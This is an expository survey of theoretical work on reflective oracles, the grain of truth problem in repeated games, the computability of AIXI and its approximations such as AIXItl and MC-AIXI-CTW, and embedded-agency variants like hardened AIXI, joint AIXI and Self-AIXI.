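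The oracle can also coordinate players who are still learning. Suppose the friends don't know each other's policies, predict each other with the mixture $\zeta$, and care only about the next reward. Suppose also that the machine underlying $\zeta$ first outputs "café" with probability 0.2 and "park" with probability 0.25, and otherwise runs forever. If the oracle assigns the remaining 0.55 to the café, both friends predict the café with probability 0.75 and go there. If it assigns the 0.55 to the park, both predict the café with probability 0.2 and go to the park. Either way, they meet on the first day, before either has any evidence about the other's policy.

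### An oracle can contain any probability measure

Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. Their proof starts from a machine that runs forever and never queries the oracle. The oracle may complete such a machine in any way, so one can fix its answers about this machine to match the desired measure after every history. One can then use the proof that reflective oracles exist to find consistent answers to all other questions while holding these fixed. A program with this oracle can recover the measure by binary search.

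For example, take the sequence whose $n$th bit is 1 if the $n$th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An oracle that completes the looping machine to this sequence solves the halting problem. This is compatible with Leike and colleagues' theorem that no machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle. The same argument shows that an oracle of this kind can't be limit-computable. There are only countably many machines, so no single oracle makes every measure computable.

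This freedom can also distort the prior. A program that loops forever can be short. If it is 10 bits long, the measure that the oracle substitutes for it gets a weight of about 1/1,000, even if no ordinary program could generate that measure. An oracle could also turn many short looping programs into environments that punish every departure from some fixed policy. A Bayesian agent could then have a dogmatic prior even with a natural UTM.

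### How this differs from the choice of UTM

Changing the oracle can change the class of hypotheses, whereas changing the UTM only changes their weights by bounded factors. When the class changes, no translator of finite length can compensate for that. With the special oracle above, a predictor makes at most about 10 errors on the halting sequence. With a limit-computable oracle, the universal predictor gives the correct next bit of the same sequence a probability of 1/2 or less infinitely often. If this happened only finitely often, a machine could store the exceptions, use the oracle to find the more probable bit everywhere else, and so decide halting.

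Each player can also use a different UTM to weight the policies in its mixture, because the convergence proof for repeated games only requires each player's mixture to dominate the class of policies. The oracle, however, determines which policies are in that class.

The choice of oracle is most like the choice of universal Turing machine (UTM) in that experience may never correct either. Friends who meet in the park every day, as they predicted, have no reason to change their forecasts. Similarly, an agent with a dogmatic prior never sees evidence against it. For pure prediction, enough data will make up for a poor UTM, but will make up for a poor oracle only if the true source is computable with that oracle.

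### Who could share an oracle?

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for human players. They do think reflective oracles capture something about people, who model each other as having roughly equal computing power. Because human computation is limited, any chain of "I think that you think" has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. The existence of limit-computable oracles makes this model "at least distantly plausible". But it doesn't follow that everyone's chain stops in the same way, as a shared oracle would require.

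They find the assumption of a shared oracle more reasonable for an agent that predicts its own future actions. Such an agent can use one oracle for its models of itself and the world, and no other agent has to agree to it. The real world doesn't need to contain an oracle either, as long as its behaviour is among the agent's hypotheses.

More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture or subagents within one mind might share an oracle. The example of the friends gives the first idea some support, since a local custom of meeting at the café would coordinate them as an oracle would. But a custom covers a limited number of situations, whereas a shared oracle has to settle infinitely many questions, including the exact probabilities to use at ties. Subagents are a better case because they could all consult the same physical component, though it could only approximate an oracle.

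### Which equilibrium?

The convergence theorem for repeated games does not guarantee a good equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both arise in equilibrium. Likewise, the friends can meet in the park forever, although both prefer the café.

A series of forum posts tried to improve on this by choosing the oracle well. The first, *cooperative oracles introduction*, describes joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. In its main example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the post proposes selecting an oracle under which both cooperate for certain.

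Requiring the oracle to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other oracle makes some machine better off without making another worse off, excludes no oracles. The class contains every machine, so for each machine that prefers an outcome, another prefers the opposite. The post proposes counting only the preferences of machines that a computation depends on, directly or indirectly, through its oracle queries. If the two players never query the oracle about a third party that prefers them to defect, that party's preferences do not count.

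A cooperative oracle would send the two friends to the café, but it can choose only among outcomes consistent with the players' programs. Ordinary best-responders in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma still defect, because defecting is better for each whatever the other does. If one friend preferred the café and the other the park, both meeting places would be Pareto optimal and the rule would not choose between them. The post also leaves open how a player should define a fair outcome.

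A later post, *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, also needed an assumption to construct an oracle for a given equilibrium, namely that each player's response varies continuously with the others' behaviour. Best responses do not vary continuously, because they can jump from one action to another.

The post also rules out one way of dropping the assumption. Player A tosses a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle whether A's coin lands heads with probability greater than 1/2. The probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability $r$. B makes move 3 if the answer is 0. Otherwise B asks again and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The three moves have probabilities $r^2$, $r(1-r)$ and $1-r$. At $r=1/2$ these are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and at $r=1$ they are 1, 0 and 0. The point halfway between is 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25.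 Move 1 has probability 0.625 only if $r$ is about 0.79, but then move 2 has probability about 0.166 instead of 0.125. No oracle produces the halfway point, so B's possible responses do not form the convex set that the fixed-point theorem would require.

Players who choose between two actions with a single query avoid the problem, and the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues covers every equilibrium of such players' one-shot games. For finite games, *Distributed Cooperation* reports a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would produce. The paper credits the idea to researchers at MIRI and extends it from two players with two moves each to any number of players and moves.

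The results on cooperative oracles concern players who know each other's programs. A cooperative oracle is still a reflective oracle, so the convergence theorems hold for players who learn with one, but nobody seems to have shown that these players reach better equilibria. The oracle directly affects play only by breaking ties and supplying outputs for programs that run forever, so it cannot make a player cooperate if the player's beliefs make defecting strictly better.

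### What all reflective oracles have in common

Wyeth and colleagues prove that every estimable measure is computable with every reflective oracle, and they ask whether this is true of any other measure. Their method for constructing a limit-computable oracle suggests that it is not.

The method searches a tree in which each node at level $k$ is a table of approximate answers to the first $k$ questions. A program can check whether running the machines for $k$ steps shows that the table is inconsistent. Each table has finitely many extensions, and every infinite path through consistent tables converges to a reflective oracle.

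Suppose that one machine, completed by the oracle, produced the measure $\nu$ on every infinite path. Then $\nu$ would be estimable, because an ordinary program could explore the tree level by level until all the remaining tables gave nearly the same probability. This must happen at some finite level because each table has only finitely many extensions.

If $\nu$ isn't estimable, every machine fails to produce $\nu$ on some path, and a finite table on that path is enough to show the error. We start from a table where the first machine is wrong. The same argument applies to the part of the tree above that table, so that part contains a table where the second machine is wrong too. Continuing through all the machines gives an infinite path, and hence a reflective oracle with which no machine produces $\nu$.

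The measures that all reflective oracles have in common therefore seem to be exactly the estimable ones. The argument depends on the lemma that every infinite path converges to a reflective oracle. The argument also implies that if a policy is not estimable, some reflective oracle has a class that does not contain it.

### Other solutions to the grain of truth problem

Wyeth and colleagues also ask how central reflective oracles are among the solutions to the grain of truth problem, and how close to unique. One precise version of the question is whether a limit-computable class of policies that has the grain of truth property and contains every estimable policy must be the class belonging to some reflective oracle. Limit-computability and the inclusion of every estimable policy both matter. If the class did not have to contain every estimable policy, small classes such as the grim triggers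 would be counterexamples.

Kusum gives a partial answer for prediction. For any fixed reflective oracle, the class contains a predictor that dominates every hypothesis in it, and the class consists of exactly the hypotheses computable from that predictor's forecasts. The class can therefore be described in terms of this predictor, without mentioning the oracle. But Kusum starts from a reflective oracle and does not show that every predictor that dominates all hypotheses computable from its own forecasts comes from one. The reflective universal inductor in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* would be a natural case to test, because it is defined directly through a mixture's predictions.

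### Players with different oracles

If two oracles give the same class of policies, the convergence proof for repeated games works unchanged, because each player's mixture still dominates the other's policy. The players therefore need to share only the class, not the oracle. Any player can also learn to predict an opponent whose policy is estimable, because every oracle's class contains all estimable policies. But a best response to $\zeta$ need not be estimable, and if it isn't, some oracles give a class that doesn't contain it.

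Even then, the players may do well, because their predictions only have to be right about the moves actually made. Suppose the two friends have different oracles and keep missing each other by swapping places every day. An ordinary program can generate this pattern, so it is among both friends' hypotheses. Each learns to predict where the other will go next and goes there, and they meet. The same holds for any pattern a program can generate, so the friends can keep missing each other only at random or in a pattern no program can generate.

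Matching pennies is harder, because the shared oracle keeps each player's forecast at 1/2. If player 2 has a different oracle, nothing ties that oracle's answers to player 1's forecast. The feedback loop that Foster and Young describe then seems likely, although no one appears to have proved whether such players converge.

Giving the players a more powerful oracle does not solve the problem. For any two reflective oracles, we can encode all their answer probabilities in a single measure and choose a third reflective oracle that makes this measure computable. A machine with the third oracle can imitate the other two, so a player who has it can learn to predict both original players, but they may be unable to predict that player.

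## How close to computable can these agents be?

No computer can run AIXI or implement a reflective oracle, but some of these are closer to computable than others. A program can approximate some of them, although nobody can tell how good the approximation is at any moment. For others, no program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer.

### Counting nested limits

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how incomputable a quantity is. The quantity's level is roughly the number of nested limits a program needs to reach it.

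Take the question whether a given program ever halts. We can run it and guess "no" until it halts, then switch to "yes". The guess changes at most once, so it converges to the truth after one limit. Whether the program halts on every possible input is a harder question. Let $g(j,k)$ be 1 if the program has halted on each of the first $j$ inputs within $k$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The answer is

$$\lim_{j\to\infty}\,\lim_{k\to\infty}\,g(j,k)$$

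Two limits are needed. For a fixed number of inputs, the guess settles as the running time grows. These settled guesses then settle as the number of inputs grows.

The computable level of the hierarchy is $\Delta_1$. One limit gives $\Delta_2$, the limit-computable level, and two nested limits give $\Delta_3$. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter describe the same levels using oracles, where a machine reaches each level with a halting oracle for the level below. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because this is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approximate. A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm, a program that always has a current answer, which eventually becomes right.

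### AIXI's level

Leike and Hutter extended these results in a journal paper, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. The table gives their upper bounds for several agents, and their lower bounds where they list them. An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is one whose expected reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy |
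|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | one limit | computable |
| Knows its environment, which is lower semicomputable | two limits; for some environments one is too few | one limit; for some environments not computable |
| AIXI | two limits; for some UTMs not computable | one limit; for some UTMs not computable |
| BayesExp | two limits | one limit |

Exact optimality requires one extra limit in every row, because estimates can never confirm an exact tie. An agent that knows its environment can choose the left lever until it finds that the right one is better. This guess changes at most once, but no program can always determine whether it is final. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can calculate both levers' values to within 0.005 and choose the one with the higher estimate.

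AIXI starts one level higher, since it can approximate its beliefs only in the limit. An $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is therefore limit-computable even with an infinite horizon, which was the main result of the 2015 paper. Leike and Hutter (2015) give a limit-computable version of BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and this version is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

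The gap between the upper and lower bounds for exact AIXI is wide. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but the lower bound they list for it in the table's setting shows only that it isn't computable, which is much weaker. The proof of that bound also uses a specially chosen UTM. The stronger lower bound is for an agent that knows one purpose-built environment. Nobody seems to have established whether AIXI needs both limits for every UTM.

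### Two definitions of value

Some published upper bounds for AIXI are three nested limits, one more than the bounds in the table. They define value differently, and the two definitions give different results for environments that stop producing percepts.

Suppose the red lever gives a reward of 1, after which the environment never produces another percept, while the blue lever gives 0.05 at every step forever. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the rewards total 1 for red and 0.5 for blue. The recursive value function adds up rewards as they arrive, so red has the higher value. Hutter's original definition, the iterative value function, fixes a horizon, counts only the histories still running at that horizon, and then moves the horizon towards infinity. The red lever's history has stopped, so its reward doesn't count and its value is 0. Leike and Hutter argue for the recursive definition because,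 unlike the iterative one, it maximises expected reward.

The recursive definition is also easier to compute. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead or running the programs for longer never lowers the total, and a single limit can cover both. Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead can lower the total. If the environment stops producing output after step 1,000, the rewards from the first 1,000 steps count at every horizon up to 1,000 but not at horizon 1,001. The agent's estimates therefore have to converge at each horizon before it moves on to the next, so the value needs two nested limits, and breaking exact ties between actions requires a third.

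If every environment on the list always produced another percept, the two definitions would agree. But Leike's mixture over only the programs that print forever is not even limit-computable, although Solomonoff's $M$ is. In August 2026 Cole Wyeth posted *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which describes a different mixture that he claims is limit-computable, contains every computable measure and assigns no probability to the percepts stopping. Hutter and the mathematician Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible. Wyeth worked out the algorithm with Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, and he warns that the post has not been peer reviewed and may contain errors.

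A simple construction makes the claim plausible. We can list all candidate programs for computing the probability of the next bit after any history. We follow each program up to the first length at which it gives no output for some history, and use a fair coin from there on. Each item on the list is then a computable measure, because a program that fails contributes only finitely many outputs before the coin takes over. We can't know in advance which programs will fail, but we can assume that a program fails at each length until it gives its outputs. For any given history this assumption changes only finitely many times, so the weighted average of the measures converges.

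Wyeth's post is about prediction, but an agent that planned with such a mixture would have an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy at the same level as AIXI's, without the dispute over silence. Like AIXI, though, it would not be on its own list.

The definitions behind all these bounds are still being corrected. Leike's hierarchy for real-valued functions has a small technical fault. One of its classes doesn't quite match the functions that a program can approximate from above. Wyeth linked to a journal article on the subject in a June 2026 post called *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*. A commenter on the post described the purpose as showing that a machine built out of Solomonoff induction needs no stronger oracle than Solomonoff induction does.

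### Finding a reflective oracle by search

The original existence proof did not establish whether any reflective oracle was in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein settled this in 2016 by constructing one that is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to more than two output symbols.

At stage $k$, the search program works with a table of approximate answers to the first $k$ questions. Each answer is a probability of saying "yes" and must be a multiple of $2^{-k}$, so at stage 3 the possible answers are 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1.

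To test a table, the program runs each of the machines in those questions for $k$ steps, on every possible sequence of random bits. If a machine asks about a question whose answer in the table is $v$, the program supplies "yes" with probability $v-2^{-k}$ and "no" with probability $1-v-2^{-k}$, and otherwise stops the machine. It also stops any machine that asks a question beyond the first $k$. The margins make the result cautious. Whatever the exact answers turn out to be, if they are close to the table's, the machine will produce each output at least as often as in the test. The table fails if an output's probability is already above a threshold and the table doesn't say "yes", or if the probability can no longer reach the threshold and the table doesn't say "no". (Further conditions ensure that each machine's answers switch from "yes" to "no" at a single point, and that these points can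 add up to 1.)

We can apply the test to the machine that queries the oracle on whether it will output A with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite. Let $v$ be the candidate probability that the oracle answers 1. At stage 3, the machine outputs A with probability at least $7/8-v$ and B with probability at least $v-1/8$. If $v$ is below 3/8, A's probability is above 1/2, so the answer should have been 1. If $v$ is above 5/8, A's probability is below 1/2, so the answer should have been 0. Only 3/8, 4/8 and 5/8 pass the test. At stage 10, only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass, and the remaining values converge to 1/2, the probability that every reflective oracle must give.

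Each new table must extend the previous one, meaning that no old answer may move by more than $2^{-k-1}$. The search goes from table to table, each time choosing an extension that passes the test, and backs up when there is none. It succeeds for two reasons. First, some reflective oracle exists by the fixed-point theorem, and rounding its answers to the nearest multiple of $2^{-k}$ at each stage gives an infinite chain of tables that pass, each extending the one before. Second, each table has only finitely many extensions, so the search can return to any given stage only finitely often. The first table eventually stops changing, then the second, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the answers in the settled tables converge to a reflective oracle.

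A wrong answer can go undetected for a very long time. Suppose the 20th question is whether a certain machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the machine computes for a million steps before it outputs 1. A table with the answer 0 ("no") passes every test for a million stages, and then all its extensions fail. The answer can't drift from 0 to 1, because the permitted changes after stage 20 add up to less than a millionth. So the search has to try every table that builds on the wrong answer before it returns to stage 20. Even at stage 10 there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables for a single output symbol.

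No program can work out in advance how long to wait. If one could, the oracle's answers would be estimable, and an ordinary program could imitate any machine that queries the oracle. One of those machines is a predictor that dominates every computable measure. Like Solomonoff's $M$, this predictor can't be estimable, because a program could then always output the symbol to which the predictor assigns lower probability.

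### What the anytime algorithm gives

If all the machines use this oracle, every policy in the class $\mathcal{P}^O$ is limit-computable, including the exactly optimal ones, because the search also finds the oracle's answers at exact ties. A reflective version of AIXI is therefore lower in the arithmetical hierarchy than the bound for AIXI itself.

The result is a stochastic anytime algorithm. Given a history, a program can run the search for a while, use the current tables in place of the oracle and draw an action at random. As the running time grows, its action probabilities converge to the correct ones. Thompson sampling can be approximated in the same way, so Wyeth and colleagues can state their theorem for unknown games without mentioning oracles: there are limit-computable policies that lead players in any computable game to converge to $\varepsilon$-best responses.

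The algorithm also helps justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. The search is deterministic, so players who run the same search program, with the questions in the same order, end up with the same oracle. At any moment, however, one player may have searched further than another, so their tables may disagree.

The theorem assumes that the limit has been reached at every step of the game. Each new history raises new questions, and there is no computable bound on how long their answers take to settle. A player that spends an hour on each move, or any amount of time a program could calculate in advance, is itself a program, so another program with more time can calculate its forecasts and contradict them at every move. The guarantees therefore don't apply to such a player, however large its time budget. The algorithm also doesn't signal when an answer is still wrong, which is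 dangerous if one of the available actions is a trap.

### How weak can the oracle be?

No reflective oracle is estimable, but some are limit-computable. Kusum (August 2026) still gives limit-computable as the known level for a reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues list the computability of these oracles as future work. The hierarchy has few distinctions between estimable and limit-computable, but computability theory has finer ones.

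The consistent guessing problem is to guess the output of any program that outputs 0 or 1 if it halts. The guess must be correct if the program halts. If the program runs forever, either guess is acceptable, and there is no need to detect that it never halts. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this task is strictly easier than deciding which programs halt.

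Such a device would be enough to find a reflective oracle without backtracking. When the search has two tables to choose from, we write a program that explores the extensions of both in parallel and outputs the number of the one that fails first. The device guesses this output, and the search takes the other table. If only one table can be extended forever, the program halts and the guess is right. If both can, either choice works.

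The reverse also seems to hold. A reflective oracle, asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, must answer correctly if the program halts and may give any answer if it doesn't. In the second case its answer may be random, but we can store the first answer and reuse it. If the reverse does hold, reflective oracles are about as hard to obtain as consistent guesses, and some are strictly weaker than a halting oracle. By the low basis theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare (1972), a search of this type always has a solution so weak that a machine with an ordinary halting oracle could decide which programs halt when given access to that solution. This argument is a sketch, and a proof would need to treat the random answers with particular care.

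### AIXItl and the limits of proof

An agent that really runs needs a limit on its computing time. Hutter defined one together with AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and lets each of them compute for at most $t$ steps per move. Every program proposes an action and claims a value, the reward it expects to collect from then on. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never claim more than their true value under AIXI's mixture.
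2. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs for $t$ steps each.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl uses only programs that have a proof, of the permitted length, that they never overestimate their own value. Without this requirement, a program that always reported the maximum value would always be selected. By AIXI's standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the length and time limits that has such a proof. Programs without one are excluded, even if they perform well.

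With $l=100$ and $t$ equal to a million, AIXItl takes on the order of $10^{36}$ steps per move, and each extra bit of program length doubles that. *From AGI to ASI* says that the computing needs of brute-force algorithms in this field grow very rapidly for only linear improvements in intelligence, and considers these algorithms more interesting in theory than in practice.

AIXItl's dependence on proof is a weakness even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on bad universal priors introduced the Gödel prior, alongside the indifference and dogmatic priors, to target AIXItl. Under the Gödel prior, a given formal system can prove facts about the outcomes of at most finitely many computations.

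A simple machine shows how that can happen. Before $U'$ produces any percept, it checks every proof of up to $N$ symbols for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it finds one, it gives reward 0 forever. Otherwise it behaves like the ordinary machine $U$. If arithmetic is consistent, as practically everyone believes, $U$ and $U'$ produce the same percepts for every program and so define the same mixture, and AIXI acts the same with either. But to prove that some policy earns more than zero on $U'$, AIXItl first has to prove that no contradiction turns up within $N$ symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proofs of this fact within arithmetic grow without bound as $N$ increases. For large enough $N$, every such proof exceeds AIXItl's length limit. No program can then provably claim a value above 0, so all programs tie and the agent's choice has nothing to do with reward.

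The dogmatic prior changes the weights of the hypotheses, whereas this example keeps the weights the same and changes only the description of the machine. An agent that estimated values by running $U'$ and looking at the results would be slow to start but would otherwise act as before.

### An agent that ran

Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and two colleagues published the best-known working approximation in 2011. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses no proofs and replaces both steps that make AIXI infeasible.

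Instead of all programs, its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits of the history. A tree may look at only one earlier bit in some situations and at many in others. There are 26 such trees of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less, and the experiments used much deeper ones. A technique from data compression, context tree weighting (CTW), nevertheless averages over all of them exactly, by storing one number per node:

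$$P(\text{node})=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(\text{node})+\tfrac12\,P(\text{child}_0)\,P(\text{child}_1)$$

The first term is for the case where no further context matters at the node, so it depends only on counts. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the probability of another one is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. The second term uses context from one bit further back. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth, while the number of trees grows faster than exponentially with depth. Each extra branching reduces a tree's weight, so the mixture favors simple trees, much as AIXI favors short programs.

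For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search (the "MC" in its name). It samples possible futures from its own model, mostly for actions that have looked good so far.

The researchers tested the agent, which started without the rules, on small games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. With enough experience, it came close to optimal play on most of the small problems. In Pac-Man it improved steadily but remained well short of good play. *On the Computability of AIXI* counts it among the "impressive applications" that AIXI inspired.

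Later work used parts of the agent more than the complete agent. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues used a model related to CTW to measure how unfamiliar a screen was, so that an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge would seek out new rooms. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Ng returned to the complete agent in 2022, gave it logical features of the history instead of raw bits, and tested it on controlling epidemics in a contact network. The small agents that Aslanides and colleagues ran in mazes are part of the same line of work.

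None of these agents has a grain of truth when it plays agents of its own kind. If two copies of MC-AIXI-CTW play each other, each copy's next move depends on a model fitted to the whole history and on random samples from that model. A context tree of limited depth looks only at recent bits and can't represent this, so each player's model class omits its true opponent. The copies might still play well, as programs with wrong models often do, but the convergence theorems don't guarantee it.

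### Bounded reflective oracles

The 2015 paper that defined reflective oracles already contains a computable version. Its theorem about games turns a finite set of questions into a finite game, and a program can approximate an equilibrium of that game as closely as desired. But with 100 questions and at most 10 queries per machine, the game has 2,100 players, and no known algorithm finds equilibria efficiently in general.

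An agent in a long game needs answers for ever longer histories, so a fixed finite set of answers is not enough. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, tries limiting running time instead. The oracle has to be right only about machines that finish within a time limit that depends on the length of their input. The obvious way to state this limit fails, because machines can use the oracle to give themselves more time.

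To see how, let $T$ be a program that takes an extremely long time to output an answer. Given a number $n$, machine $A$ runs $T$ for $n$ steps. If $T$ has finished, $A$ outputs its answer. If not, $A$ asks the oracle what $A$ would output on $2^n$ and outputs the reply. Writing down $2^n$ takes only about $n$ binary digits, so $A$ is fast on every input. But the inputs grow quickly with each call, from 10 to 1,024 to a number with 309 decimal digits. If the oracle were right about $A$ on every input, $A$ would output the answer of any program $T$ that halts, which no computable oracle can provide.

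The post avoids this by fixing the budget at the start of the chain. A machine with a given budget may ask only about machines whose running time and queries fit within that budget, and the same rule applies to the machines it asks about. If a machine being asked about exceeds the budget, the oracle may give any answer. Each budget then allows only finitely many questions, so consistent answers exist and a program can search for them.

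These oracles are still powerful. A machine can simulate a few steps of a long computation and then ask the oracle about the machine that continues from there, so the computation can run far longer than the budget as long as its intermediate state stays small. The oracle can also solve search problems. A machine that guesses a solution at random and checks it has some tiny chance of success if a solution exists and none if it doesn't, so a question with a low enough threshold distinguishes the two cases. Supplying the oracle's answers is hard, because with questions of up to 50 bits, about $10^{15}$ answers have to be consistent with one another.

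The post's author says the theorems took about two hours and expects that a reflective version of AIXItl is possible, but does not construct one. A commenter thought the existence proof wasn't rigorous but would likely work, and wanted an upper bound on what the oracles can do.

### The missing theorem

A bounded solution to the grain of truth problem would need a class of policies that run within some time limit, where the best responses to beliefs over the class also run within that limit. No one seems to have published a proof that such a class exists.

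For example, suppose the class contains every policy with a program of at most 30 bits that takes at most one second per move. A player who doesn't know which of these policies the opponent uses, and who predicts by running them all, needs about two billion seconds, or 68 years, for one prediction. This player is therefore not in the class. A larger limit makes the class bigger, but the best response is again outside it.

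Sampling might close part of the gap. A player could run 1,000 policies drawn at random and predict the opponent's first move to within a few percentage points. This gets harder as the game goes on, because the player has to sample from the policies that agree with everything it has seen. After 25 moves, each of which a random policy would match half the time, only about one policy in 33 million still fits, and finding one by blind sampling brings the computation back to its original level.

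Bounded reflective oracles avoid the regress by moving the heavy computation outside the players. If every player has an oracle that answers bounded questions instantly, a best response can need no more computation than the policies it responds to, much as in the unbounded theory. Players who had to compute the oracle's answers themselves would far exceed their own computation limit. A useful theorem would therefore have to allow players to be slightly wrong about one another and quantify the reward they lose as a result over a game of realistic length. The existing convergence proofs don't help with this, because they rely on weights as small as $2^{-K}$ and don't bound the learning time.

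## Can the theory describe an agent that is part of its own world?

The world can overheat, rewire or crush a real computer, and so change or destroy the agent running on it. AIXI's dualistic model leaves this out. Its agent is much like a person playing a video game, because nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain.

### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot carries the computer that runs AIXI in its head, and could drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict that the percepts stop when the anvil lands, and AIXI counts the reward as 0 from then on. But no hypothesis has the anvil stopping the computation that chooses the actions, because that computation isn't part of any program AIXI considers. AIXI has also never experienced its own destruction. Critics of AIXI call this the anvil problem. If the robot has watched anvils crush other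 robots, a short program may predict that its own percepts would stop too, but nothing guarantees that such a program gets most of the weight.

In a related example from Nate Soares of MIRI, a box holds ten prizes and gives each agent one. An agent could take all ten by cracking the box with a heavy computation, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI could never recognize that thinking harder heats it up. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers the example weak because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations can learn from experience which of them produce heat. Wyeth thinks the real difficulty arises when damage makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not choose. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it cannot anticipate this.

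Samuel Alexander suggested the simple case of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation flips bits in its controls. Suppose AIXI controls the robot and earns a reward of 0.5 per step outside a contaminated room. Inside, it earns 1 whenever the robot collects waste and 0 whenever the robot drops it, and radiation turns four out of five attempts to collect into drops. AIXI's history records what the robot's arm did, not what AIXI chose. The history correctly shows that collecting earns 1 and dropping earns 0, so AIXI goes back in, planning to collect every time. It averages 0.2 per step and never learns to stay out.

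Wyeth's reply relies on "off-policy" histories, which contain actions that the agent's own policy would not have chosen. He and Hutter designed a variant of AIXI, which he now calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and replaces the recorded actions in its history with those choices. The robot's history now contains five attempts to collect, with rewards of, say, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The agent treats the corruption as a property of the room, estimates a reward of 0.2 for collecting there, and stays outside.

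This works only if the damage leaves the recalculation intact and the agent survives long enough to gather evidence. The agent might learn from small doses of radiation that physical damage spoils its actions, and then expect worse from an anvil. That generalisation would come from its prior, and Wyeth has not proved that the agent will make it.

### Putting the agent's actions into the model

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print actions and percepts alternately, and it plans using the probability of the next percept given everything so far. The agent's own actions therefore count as evidence. If it presses a button, programs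 that predicted the press gain weight, and so do their predictions about what happens next.

Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Its actions come from planning over all programs, so in general no program on the list generates them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They used about the simplest environment possible, in which each reward copies the last action, 0 or 1. Adapting Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result about repeated bits, they proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture can't fail in this way, because the copying environment is on its list with a fixed weight and predicts every reward with certainty.

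Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled model learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks. The original model must therefore fail because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. It learns that the wrong reward won't come, but it keeps giving a substantial probability to no percept coming at all.

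Neither result settles how joint AIXI behaves. Only an incomputable sequence of actions can defeat it, and nobody knows whether its own policy ever produces one that does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to random environments, though this is open. They also mention a mixture that keeps joint AIXI's hypotheses but scores each only by how well it predicted the percepts. This mixture dominates both joint AIXI's model and AIXI's, but they do not develop an agent from it.

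A reflective oracle removes the difficulty because a machine with the oracle can compute the agent's actions, so the joint history is among the hypotheses. The theorems about prediction then apply again, without any adversary.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed a different kind of self-model in 2023. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest value on the assumption that $\zeta$ chooses all its later actions:

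$$a_t\in\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The agent plans only one action ahead at a time, but it effectively plans further ahead as its self-model $\zeta$ learns. At first the agent improves on $\zeta$ by one step. As $\zeta$ learns to predict those improved choices, improving on it by one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Game-playing systems such as MuZero use a similar method. They train a network to predict the results of a search, then search again with the improved network.

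Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI. One assumption is that the class of policies it considers includes its own, and they gave no example of such a class. The policies computable with a reflective oracle form one, because they include both the mixture and the policy that picks the best action against that mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Wyeth and colleagues reached this result independently.

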